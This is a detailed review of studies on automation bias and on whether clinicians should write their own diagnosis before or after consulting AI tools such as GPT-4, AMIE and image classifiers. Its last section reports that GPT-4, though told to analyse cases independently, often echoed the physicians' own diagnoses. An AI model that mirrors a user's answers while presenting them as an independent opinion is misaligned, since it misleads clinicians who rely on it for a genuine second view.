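The researchers suggest that interns resisted the wrong diagnoses because inexperienced doctors reason more deliberately. This is hard to reconcile with the heart-attack simulation, in which students were much easier to mislead than physicians. A simpler explanation is that the study was too small to detect the effect of any suggestion, right or wrong. Results for individual cases were erratic. For example, all 12 interns who read the heart-failure letter without a suggestion diagnosed it correctly, compared with 11 of the 16 whose letter named heart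 failure.

This result counts against Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument, because if wrong suggestions from colleagues reliably lowered accuracy, the referral letters should have done so too. But it does not justify keeping the term "automation bias", since other experiments have found large effects from human suggestions.

### Earlier experiments with AI advice

Researchers studied wrong AI suggestions before physicians had chatbots. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021), Harada, Katsukura and colleagues used a system that takes a patient's history automatically and lists ten possible diagnoses. Twenty-two physicians at a Japanese university hospital read 16 case histories and had two minutes to write up to three diagnoses for each. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's list. The researchers chose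 the cases so that the list omitted the correct diagnosis in eight of them.

Physicians included the correct diagnosis 57.4% of the time with the list and 56.3% without it. Those who saw the list did better than those who didn't when it was right (84.1% against 72.7%) and worse when it was wrong (30.7% against 38.6%). Neither difference was statistically significant, and a rough confidence interval for the change in accuracy with wrong lists runs from a loss of 22 percentage points to a gain of 6.

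In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), by the same team, 70.2% of the diagnoses written by physicians who had an AI-generated list matched something on it, compared with 55.1% for physicians who never saw it. Many apparent cases of copying were therefore diagnoses that physicians would have thought of anyway. In 14.8% of answers, every diagnosis the physician wrote was a wrong one from the list. The team called these "commission errors", but some physicians would have made the same mistakes without the list.

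Most residents and senior physicians said they thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns said they looked at it soon after reading the case. Interns also made the most commission errors, 25.0% compared with 12.5% for residents and 9.4% for senior physicians. This fits the argument for thinking first, but only five interns took part, and interns also know less medicine.

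The last column below gives an estimated harmful switch rate for Harada's trial, the heart-attack simulation and the referral-letter experiment, because all three included people who received no suggestion.

| Participants and source of the wrong suggestion | Correct with no suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, family physician (Meyer and colleagues) | 92% | 27% | 71% |
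| Physicians, family physician (Meyer and colleagues) | 95% | 65% | 32% |
| Interns, GP's letter (Staal and colleagues) | 46% | 51% | None |
| Physicians, AI list (Harada and colleagues) | 39% | 31% | 21% |

These results don't suggest that physicians are more likely to accept wrong suggestions from AI than from colleagues. The comparison is rough, though, because a list of ten possibilities puts less pressure on a physician than a single named diagnosis, and the heart attack case was much easier than Harada's eight cases.

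The largest drops in accuracy come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In this study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced these suggestions, but the researchers had set them in advance. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

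| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating, suggestion right | Correct rating, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the study had no group without suggestions, so these falls of 37 to 60 points combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The radiologists also had to choose a category on a graded scale, where a suggestion can easily change a borderline judgement.

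### How much harm reaches the overall results

Wrong suggestions can often mislead physicians yet lower their overall accuracy only slightly, if such suggestions are rare. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) collected 736 answers from 46 physicians to dermatology questions. The physicians answered alone, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. In 48 instances the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these (35%), which was 2.3% of all answers. They also changed six correct answers to wrong ones when the model was right. In total, 23 correct answers became wrong and 110 wrong answers became correct, raising physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

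The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above or below 25% in 38 of 560 assessments, while right advice led them to correct a mistaken one in 29. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the denominator includes assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher when the expert was initially right and the advice was wrong.

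If participants had never given up a correct answer, accuracy would have been about 3 percentage points higher in the dermatology study and 7 points higher in the pathology experiment. Participants in both studies made their own judgement before they saw the advice, so answering first did not prevent these losses.

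## Whether committing first helps clinicians reject wrong suggestions

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up 35% of their correct answers when the model was wrong, but they might have given up more if they had seen its reply first. To test this, researchers need to assign some clinicians to each order and include cases that the AI gets wrong. A dermatology experiment with 153 primary care physicians and an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists did both.

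### The dermatology experiment

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, reports the larger experiment. The physicians, who had practiced for an average of six years, and 320 medical students each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, the rash pityriasis rosea, or a lymphoma of the skin. Another 623 people with no medical background had the easier task of deciding whether each of 12 moles was a melanoma or harmless.

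Every image came with an AI prediction. The researchers chose images so that the AI would be wrong on about 2.5 of the 12 for physicians and students, and on exactly two for lay people. They randomly assigned each participant to one of two orders and one of four kinds of explanation.

- **Human-first:** participants answered without the AI, then saw its prediction and could revise.
- **AI-first:** participants saw the prediction together with the image and answered. The researchers then hid the prediction and asked them to reconsider.

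The AI-first group had a second round so that everyone made two decisions per image and no group would do better just from having an extra chance to think.

An image classifier predicted each diagnosis, and OpenAI's GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote reasons for the prediction, even when it was wrong. Participants could not question GPT-4V or ask it for a differential. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a single diagnosis with a written justification, which is only part of what happens when a physician consults a chatbot.

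### Accuracy under the two orders

The table shows how much more or less accurate people were when they answered first. For physicians, it counts only the diagnosis at the top of their list.

| Human-first minus AI-first, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Physicians | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | −22.6 (−29.7 to −15.4) | −5.4 (−7.6 to −3.3) |
| Final answer | −2.0 (−9.1 to 5.0) | 0.5 (−1.7 to 2.6) |

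The first row shows only that the AI was useful, because the human-first group had not yet seen the AI's output. The two groups' final answers were about equally good.

This comparison is slightly uneven because the human-first group gave its final answers with the prediction on the screen, while the AI-first group gave them with it hidden. This seems to have mattered little. Hiding the prediction changed the accuracy of physicians in the AI-first group by only 2.3 points (−3.8 to 8.4), presumably because they remembered it. The coefficients from the researchers' statistical model can also be used to compare the two groups when both could see the prediction. The human-first group was then ahead by a negligible 0.2 points among physicians and 0.7 among lay people.

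Overall accuracy could still hide a difference on the images the AI got wrong. According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes on those images for both physicians and lay people. But its tables do not compare accuracy on those images between participants who saw the AI first and those who answered first. The evidence for the claim is a separate measure of deference to the AI.

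### What the deference measure counts

Xu and colleagues call a participant "deferential" if their final answer was wrong on every image the AI got wrong. Among physicians who received GPT-4V's explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher under AI-first. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that these explanations, when they came first, "produced particularly strong deference" even among physicians.

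The 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19, so a gap of 19 points amounts to roughly four physicians. After adjustment for differences such as age and experience, the gap shrinks to 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.4 to 28.6. The adjusted gap was 9 to 10 points for two of the other kinds of explanation and essentially zero for the fourth. None of the four adjusted gaps was statistically significant, and according to the preprint's supplement, there was no significant difference by order among physicians.

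The measure also labels many physicians deferential when they are not. Without AI, physicians listed the right condition first only 11.5% of the time. If they do equally well on the images the AI gets wrong, a physician who ignores the AI completely has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing two such images in a row, and a 69% chance of missing three. About three-quarters of physicians would therefore count as deferential even if the AI had no influence on them.

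This is less of a problem for lay people, who were right 70% of the time without AI. A lay person who ignored the AI would miss both images the AI got wrong only about 9% of the time, if those images were no harder than the rest. The deferential share among lay people was 7 to 10 points higher under AI-first for each of the four kinds of explanation. None of these differences was significant on its own, but their average is about 9 points, with a rough confidence interval of 4 to 15. The same calculation for physicians gives about 8 points, with an interval from −1 to 17.

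The experiment therefore provides reasonable evidence that lay people follow an AI's mistakes more often when they see its answer first, but the evidence for physicians is only suggestive. Xu and colleagues call their findings "clear evidence" for a human-first workflow, but they wrote a few pages earlier that the order of decisions may not influence final performance.

### Whether physicians really resisted wrong predictions

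The experiment's most widely reported result is that physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. It changed by 0 to 2 points, depending on the kind of explanation, while lay people's fell by 15 to 21 points. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's interpretation that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training, so they catch a bad explanation.

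But a group whose accuracy starts at 11.5% cannot fall far. Only the physicians in the human-first groups, about 76 people, answered before seeing the AI. If each saw 2.5 wrong predictions and was right on 11.5% of those images beforehand, together they had about 22 correct answers to lose. That is five or six for each kind of explanation, and losing one or two of those would barely show in the results.

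Accuracy also doesn't capture most of the ways a wrong prediction could influence a physician. A physician who first diagnosed psoriasis in a patient with Lyme disease and then switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis of eczema scored zero both times. Physicians were usually wrong before they saw the AI's prediction, so they could have adopted many of its mistakes without becoming less accurate. A better test would count how often their final answer matched the AI's wrong one.

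The comparison with medical students has a similar weakness. After adjustment, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, which is plausible. But people who know more dermatology will correctly diagnose more of the images the AI got wrong, and so count as deferential less often, even if they are no better at resisting advice. This also helps explain why deferential physicians were 19 points less accurate before seeing the AI's advice. Xu told MIT News that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray, but some of that relationship follows from the definition of deference.

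The low starting point also limits how well the experiment can detect an effect of order. In the most extreme case, physicians in the AI-first group would lose every correct answer on the images the AI got wrong, and those in the human-first group would keep them all. Overall accuracy would then differ by only about 2.4 percentage points (11.5% of 2.5 images out of 12). The confidence interval for the final answers is 14 points wide, so the experiment would probably have missed even this difference. The finding of equal accuracy is therefore not evidence against answering first, and the deference result is not strong evidence for it.

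Easier images would have helped Xu and colleagues detect a difference between the two orders more than extra physicians would have. In the earlier worked example, clinicians would be right on 37.5% of the cases with wrong suggestions under AI-first and 60% under clinician-first. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 75 answers to such cases in each order, or somewhat more because answers from the same physician tend to be similar. Xu and colleagues collected about 190 in each order, but on images that few physicians could solve.

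### The four kinds of explanation

All participants saw the AI's prediction. Some saw only the AI's confidence alongside it, while others saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the AI's output.

| Explanation | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all images |
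|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) repeats the published article's figures for predictions with and without written reasons.

Written reasons made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for confidence only, because the AI was right on ten of the 12 images. On these figures, written reasons would help more than confidence alone if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But lay people were poor judges of the reasons. When the prediction was right, written reasons that dermatologists had rated low in quality still improved lay people's accuracy more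 than low-quality heat maps or similar images did.

Physicians improved least with written reasons, although the difference from confidence alone (8.1 points) could be due to chance. The reasons may still have helped them judge when they were likely to be right, since the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows when they are probably wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, which would be valuable even if their own diagnosis were no better.

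According to Zewe, the researchers suggest that having users give a hypothesis first, and then having the AI point out other conditions to consider, might be more effective than giving users more detailed explanations. The experiment did not test this, because its AI offered only one diagnosis per image.

### The experiment with veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied a task at which the clinicians were much more capable. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, which owns animal hospitals, looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. An AI system gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers for all 33 findings, then saw the output and could revise them.

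The correct answer for each finding was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. They often disagreed with each other, so the last two accuracy figures in the table cover only the kinds of finding on which the researchers expected the least disagreement.

| Measure | AI-first | Clinician-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
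| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were 4 points more accurate when it was wrong and 2 points less accurate when it was right. Both differences could be due to chance, and the first has a rough confidence interval from −5 to 13 points.

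If the figures are taken at face value, answering first raises accuracy by 4 points on findings the AI gets wrong and lowers it by 2 points on findings the AI gets right. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6% of findings. With a tool that accurate, answering first would protect against some of the AI's errors but slightly lower overall accuracy.

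Fogliato and colleagues could use the 60% threshold to isolate the effect of the flag. A finding with 59% confidence is almost the same as one with 61%, but only the second has a red triangle beside it. Among radiologists who saw the AI first, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. Radiologists who answered first had given most of these answers before seeing any flags and seldom changed them, so much of their rise probably reflects real differences between findings above and below the threshold. The rise was 13 points larger in the AI-first group, and that difference is a better estimate of the flag's influence than the group's full 28-point rise.

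That influence was weaker for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged urgent findings under AI-first and 65% under clinician-first, compared with 76% and 65% of the less urgent ones. The researchers suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical findings and paid less attention to the flags. Seeing the AI first may therefore do less harm for dangerous conditions than it does on average, although the researchers chose this comparison after seeing their results.

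The experiment was small, and the researchers do not describe the assignment as random, though they balanced the groups for years of experience and previous work labelling images for AI. The radiologists had no clinical history and only one view of each animal. More importantly for physicians who consult chatbots, the AI gave only a number and a flag for each finding, without giving reasons.

### Why provisional answers protect, and what they cost

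The radiologists who answered first mostly ignored the AI's output rather than weighing it and rejecting the bad parts. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and only 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Many spent little time looking at its output.

Fogliato and colleagues offer several explanations from psychology. People dislike abandoning work they have put effort into, and they look for evidence that they were right. They also tend to feel more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal improves the result. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, like resuming an interrupted task. None of these effects depends on whether the AI is right, so they would make a clinician as likely to dismiss a good suggestion as a bad one.

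Answering first is worth the trouble only if it makes clinicians selective, so that it reduces harmful switches more than helpful ones. Clinicians who ignore all of the AI's suggestions avoid its errors, but they could do that by not consulting it. With answering first, accuracy was 4 points higher when the AI was wrong and 2 points lower when it was right. This may reflect some selectivity, but eight radiologists are too few to establish it.

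The radiologists' requests for help also complicate the argument that independent answers are valuable because they expose disagreements. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time in the AI-first group and 6% in the clinician-first group. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%, though a few radiologists who never asked for help affected these averages. Radiologists who answered first had an independent judgement to compare with the AI's, but they seemed less inclined to treat a disagreement as a warning. A hospital that adopts the clinician-first order might need a rule for when a disagreement requires a second opinion.

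Answering first did not take longer, with a median time per image of 139 seconds, compared with 152 seconds with AI-first. But radiologists who answered first found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% with AI-first, and the gap widened during the experiment. Clinicians who see little benefit from a tool may eventually stop using it.

Language models may be harder to ignore than flags. In the kidney-disease trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, clinicians who had already answered still corrected nearly half of the errors that GPT-5 could have fixed. That rate, like the 35% in Chanda's study, is far above the radiologists' 5%. Written answers with reasons or sources may be more persuasive than a red triangle, and a physician with one diagnosis has less to reconsider than a radiologist with 33 findings. Committing to a differential first may therefore protect physicians less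 from a chatbot's wrong suggestions than it protected radiologists from wrong flags, but it may also prevent fewer useful corrections.

### Other comparisons of order

Experiments outside medicine have had mixed results. In one by Green and Chen, described by Fogliato and colleagues, lay people made slightly better predictions when they had to record their own before seeing an algorithm's. Fogliato and other colleagues ran a similar experiment and found no difference between the two orders and no sign of anchoring. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, the forcing designs helped people reject wrong advice, but only one of them required people to answer before seeing the advice.

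The most favourable result with physicians comes from the experiment *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, in which those who diagnosed first were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. The radiologists did not clearly show this selectivity. The result gives reason to expect that committing first can do more than make physicians stubborn, at least when they know enough to form a sound opinion of their own.

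Everett and colleagues also randomised whether physicians answered before or after seeing the model's output, but they planted no errors in it. Their trial is therefore better evidence of what physicians lose by answering first when the model is usually right than of how well they reject its mistakes.

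## Whether committing first makes clinicians miss correct suggestions

Physicians who write a differential first may be less willing to change a wrong diagnosis when the model suggests the right one. This drawback grows as models improve and offer more corrections.

### How often clinicians turn down correct advice

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the physician's first answer was wrong and the language model's was right in 171 instances. Physicians adopted the right answer in 110 of these and missed it in the other 61, or 8.3% of all answers. They gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one in 17 instances, or 2.3% of all answers. They therefore lost more than three times as much accuracy by turning down good advice as by accepting bad advice.

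In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), a study of ear images, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to its answer in 395 of these and rejected it in 104. Only 33 of the rejections ended in a correct diagnosis. Professors rejected the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements, while senior residents did so in 16% and junior residents in 20%. The professors' greater confidence was only partly justified, since 15 of their 26 rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis.

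*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports a less favourable result for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners ended with a wrong diagnosis despite a correct AI suggestion in 16% of assessments, and a correct suggestion led them to fix a mistake in only 8%.

The table shows what clinicians did when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. It leaves out the Barrett's study because some of the examiners who ended up wrong in that study had started with the right answer.

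| Task | Chances to correct an error | Chances missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 171 | 61 (36%) |
| Kidney disease cases (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 178 | 93 (52%) |
| Ear images | Up to 450 | At most 71 (16%) |

The last row gives limits because the AI may also have been wrong in some of the cases where clinicians rejected its answer and were wrong themselves.

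These clinicians all answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the figures don't show whether answering first caused the misses. Clinicians who see the AI's answer first can also dismiss it.

### The trial that randomised the order

Everett and colleagues included a group that saw the AI's advice before answering. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 of them residents, for one-hour remote sessions. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group completed 108 cases, and the 43 in the clinician-first group completed 146.

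| | Conventional resources | Clinician-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the 19-point rubric | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Gain over conventional resources, in points (95% confidence interval) | n/a | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| Average time per case | n/a | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |

Physicians did better with GPT-4 than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after making their own assessment. Those who consulted it first scored 3.0 points higher than those who consulted it second, but the confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6, so chance could explain the difference.

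The gap was larger for the final diagnosis and next steps, where AI-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The groups differed by only 0.4 percentage points (−2.0 to 2.6) in listing the findings for and against each diagnosis. The final diagnosis and next steps make up only four of the rubric's 19 points, so the 8.9-point lead adds about 1.9 percentage points to the total score. Most of the small overall gap therefore seems to come from the part of the answer that would most directly affect a patient.

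Physicians who answered before consulting the model still benefited a good deal from it. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose afterward in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in the rest. Eight scores rose from zero to the full four points, while 11 of the 12 falls were by a single point. Perfect scores rose from 61 to 88. Excluding the 61 cases that already had perfect scores, physicians improved their answers in 52 of about 85 cases, or roughly 60%.

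Physicians who committed first raised their scores by 14.9 points on average. AI-first physicians gained about 24 points, assuming they would have started from the same level, so those who committed first got a little over 60% of the benefit. This estimate is rough because it combines a before-and-after comparison in one group with a comparison between two groups.

Stubbornness may not explain the shortfall. In the clinician-first group, GPT-4 received the physician's answers before generating its own and often repeated them, so some physicians may never have seen the correction they needed. The system also failed to show its comparison of the two opinions in 10% of that group's cases. Of the group's 43 physicians, 14 typed only what the procedure required, yet all 14 changed something in their answers after reading the model's analysis.

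Answering first also did not make physicians think less of the tool, although it had done so with the veterinary radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues. About 95% of physicians in each group said they would use it in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, so they probably already liked the idea of using it.

Physicians in the clinician-first group took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six clinician-first physicians who hadn't followed the instructions in every case, some of whom had pasted in the case without their own answers. The second figure may be closer to what the full procedure takes, but excluding people from only one group means the comparison is no longer properly randomised. For a physician who consulted a model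 about 20 patients a day, the two estimates would add 19 and 31 minutes. The actual time added could be quite different, because most physicians don't write out the findings for and against three diagnoses for every patient.

### How far to trust the result

The 8.9-point difference is the best evidence that committing first makes physicians miss correct suggestions, but it is fragile. Each physician answered several cases, and answers from the same physician tend to be alike. Everett and colleagues allowed for this when they analyzed the total score, but for the final diagnosis and next steps they used a t-test, which appears to treat every case as independent. The true uncertainty is therefore probably greater than reported. If the correlation between one physician's answers were 0.2, the confidence interval would be about a quarter wider and would just include zero, though adjusting for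 case difficulty might narrow it again. The result was also for one of several secondary outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The researchers randomised sessions instead of individuals. Up to five physicians joined each session and all received the same order, so the 70 physicians may amount to as few as 14 or 15 randomised units. With so few units, the groups are more likely to differ by chance, and they did differ in some ways. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston supplied 56% of the AI-first group but 35% of the clinician-first group, and frequent users of generative AI made up 33% of the AI-first group and 42% of the clinician-first group.

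The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers planned for 225 cases, enough for a better than 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in total score. A trial of that size could easily miss a 3-point difference, so the lack of significance doesn't show that the two orders are equally good. The confidence interval is more informative, since it ranges from AI-first being almost 8 points better in these conditions to clinician-first being less than 2 points better.

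The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the clinician-first group, who knew they could revise them and might have made less effort. The trial also had no group that took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement from 75% to 82% could come from thinking again. But physicians who used only conventional resources on the same cases in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues had a median score of 74%, which suggests that the baseline is about right. The baseline doesn't affect the comparison between the two orders, which uses only final answers.

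Everett and colleagues report two scores for GPT-4 alone, 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract. Both figures were already in the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). The published discussion gives a median of 89.5%, so the 90% may be a median and the 87% an average. If 87% is the right comparison, AI-first physicians were only 2 points behind the model and clinician-first physicians were 5 points behind.

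### Anchoring on one's own list

The idea that physicians who write a differential stay anchored to it comes mainly from a study by McDuff and colleagues. The Google researchers tested AMIE, a language model they had adapted for diagnosis, on 302 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Twenty US internists took part, and two read each case. Both first wrote three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and other ordinary resources, while the other could also use AMIE.

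| Correct diagnosis | Before any help | After search | After AMIE | AMIE alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 15.9% | 24.3% | 25.2% | 29.2% |
| Among the first ten | 33.6% | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The "before" column averages both groups, but their first lists differed. Physicians who used AMIE added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and lost it in 11, a net gain of 62. Their final lists included it 51.7% of the time, so their first lists must have included it about 31% of the time. The same calculation gives about 36% for the search group, which added it in 37 cases and lost it in 12. AMIE therefore improved physicians' lists by about 21 percentage points and search by about 8, a larger gap than the one between the final scores. Physicians took a little over seven minutes to revise a list with either tool.

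Even so, the assisted physicians did worse than AMIE alone. AMIE's own list included the correct diagnosis in 177 cases, and the physicians' final lists included it in 156, so in at least 21 cases they left out a correct diagnosis that AMIE had found. The true number is higher if they solved any cases that AMIE missed. A lack of space is an unlikely explanation, because the lists could hold ten diagnoses and their median length was eight. These physicians could have added a suggestion without dropping a diagnosis of their own, unlike the British GPs who received late support and seldom replaced their diagnosis.

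McDuff and colleagues write that clinicians "tended to anchor on their initial, unassisted" differential, and that asking for a list first might have made this worse. They base this on half-hour interviews with five of the 20 physicians, which is weak evidence because people are not very good at noticing what has influenced them. The interviews also suggested other reasons why physicians might miss correct suggestions. Physicians discarded suggestions they considered irrelevant and wanted AMIE to indicate when it was unsure, and some found that their follow-up questions could lead it to a wrong conclusion. Physicians typically asked AMIE two questions per case, so they may not always have seen the list it produced when tested alone.

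The scores for the first diagnosis loosely fit the anchoring explanation. Physicians with AMIE put the correct diagnosis first 25.2% of the time, compared with 24.3% for those with search, so most of AMIE's advantage came from diagnoses further down the list. Physicians may have added its suggestions below a first choice they were unwilling to change. But when AMIE listed the correct diagnosis, it ranked it first only half the time, so its ranking was little help in deciding which diagnosis to put first.

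This study had no comparison group of physicians who saw AMIE's list before writing their own, so it cannot show that writing the list first caused the misses.

### A study in which answering first led to more agreement

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians who committed to a diagnosis first agreed with the AI more than those who saw its answer from the start. If physicians were simply stuck on their first diagnosis, they should have agreed with it less. The study tested PULSE, a language model that also searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then again after reviewing PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output alongside the case.

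PULSE's main diagnosis was right in 47 cases and wrong in 35. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result for an individual physician. The counts are calculated from the percentages Huang and colleagues report.

| Final main diagnosis | Diagnosed first (5 physicians) | Saw PULSE with the case (6 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all cases | 48% to 56% | 45% to 62% |
| PULSE right, physician wrong (of 47 cases) | 4 to 10 | 6 to 20 |
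| PULSE wrong, physician right (of 35 cases) | 0 to 3 | 3 to 14 |

Physicians who diagnosed first missed few of PULSE's correct answers, but they were almost never right when PULSE was wrong. Critics of diagnosing first expect the opposite of the first result, and supporters expect the opposite of the second. One possible explanation is that these physicians reviewed PULSE's output in the second stage, so its answer was the last and most prominent thing they considered. Physicians who had the output from the beginning could treat it as one source among several.

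Huang and colleagues report that physicians who diagnosed the case first corrected only 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses, and they describe this as inertia. That reading is too harsh, because at least three-quarters of the remaining errors were in cases where PULSE's main diagnosis was also wrong, so agreeing with it would not have helped.

The comparison between the two groups is weak evidence about the effect of order. Huang and colleagues don't say they assigned physicians at random, only 11 took part, and all the residents were in one group. The physician who was right in 14 of the cases that PULSE got wrong may just have been a very good endocrinologist. The results still suggest that physicians don't inevitably anchor on their own diagnosis, and that whether they revise a first answer may depend on how they review the AI's.

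### What these trials leave open about wrong suggestions

Everett and colleagues planted no errors in GPT-4's output and did not report separately how physicians did when it was wrong. Because GPT-4 was usually right, any protection that answering first gave against its errors would have had little effect on the average score. The trial's design therefore favoured consulting the AI first, and ordinary use of an equally accurate model would too.

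The 12 cases in which clinician-first physicians' scores fell don't show whether committing first makes clinicians miss correct suggestions. The physicians may have followed a wrong suggestion in some of these cases and replaced a good next step with a slightly worse one in others.

The AMIE study has the opposite problem. AMIE failed to list the correct diagnosis in about 41% of cases, so physicians had many mistakes to resist, but they all wrote their own list first, so the study doesn't show whether seeing AMIE's list first would have made them do worse. McDuff and colleagues also didn't separate the cases AMIE got right from those it got wrong. Physicians dropped a correct diagnosis about as often with AMIE (11 of roughly 94) as with search (12 of roughly 109), which suggests that AMIE's mistakes seldom led them to drop a correct diagnosis.

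It is possible to work out how much protection the clinician-first order would need to provide. Suppose that answering first lowers accuracy by *c* percentage points when the model is right, and that the model is right in a share *p* of cases. To break even, answering first must raise accuracy in the remaining cases by:

**protection needed = c × p ÷ (1 − p)**

GPT-4 was mostly right in that trial, so the 8.9-point difference can serve as a rough value for *c*. The lower end of its confidence interval is 1.1. Both numbers are differences in score, not in the share of correct diagnoses, so the results are only approximate.

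| Model right in | Protection needed if the cost is 8.9 points | Protection needed if the cost is 1.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of cases | 13 points | 2 points |
| 75% | 27 points | 3 points |
| 90% | 80 points | 10 points |
| 95% | More than 100 points, so impossible | 21 points |

In the worked example near the start, answering first raised accuracy in the cases with wrong suggestions by 22.5 points, from 37.5% to 60%. If it lowers accuracy in the cases with correct suggestions by the larger amount, answering first would improve overall accuracy only when the model is right in less than about 72% of cases. With the smaller loss, it would do so when the model is right in up to about 95% of cases. Most models that physicians might consult fall between those two figures, so the advice depends on the size of the loss, which the trial leaves uncertain.

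## How the clinician's answer changes what the model says

Physicians who write their own differential first still have to decide whether to show it to the model. Many will paste it in with the case because they want to know what is wrong with their list. The model may then repeat their diagnoses, and they would lose the independent opinion that was a reason for writing the list separately.

### Overlap in the GPT-4 trial

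Everett and colleagues tried to prevent this in their clinician-first group by instructing GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. GPT-4 did not appear to be doing so in the transcripts, and the researchers checked after the trial. They sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group, and counted how often the model's supposedly independent analysis contained everything a physician had proposed.

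| | Model received the case and the physician's answers | Model received only the case |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared | 48% | 3% |
| All of the physician's next steps appeared | 52% | 24% |

According to the paper's methods, both columns use answers that clinician-first physicians wrote before consulting the model, so the AI-first physicians, who answered after reading the model's output, can't have affected the comparison by copying it.

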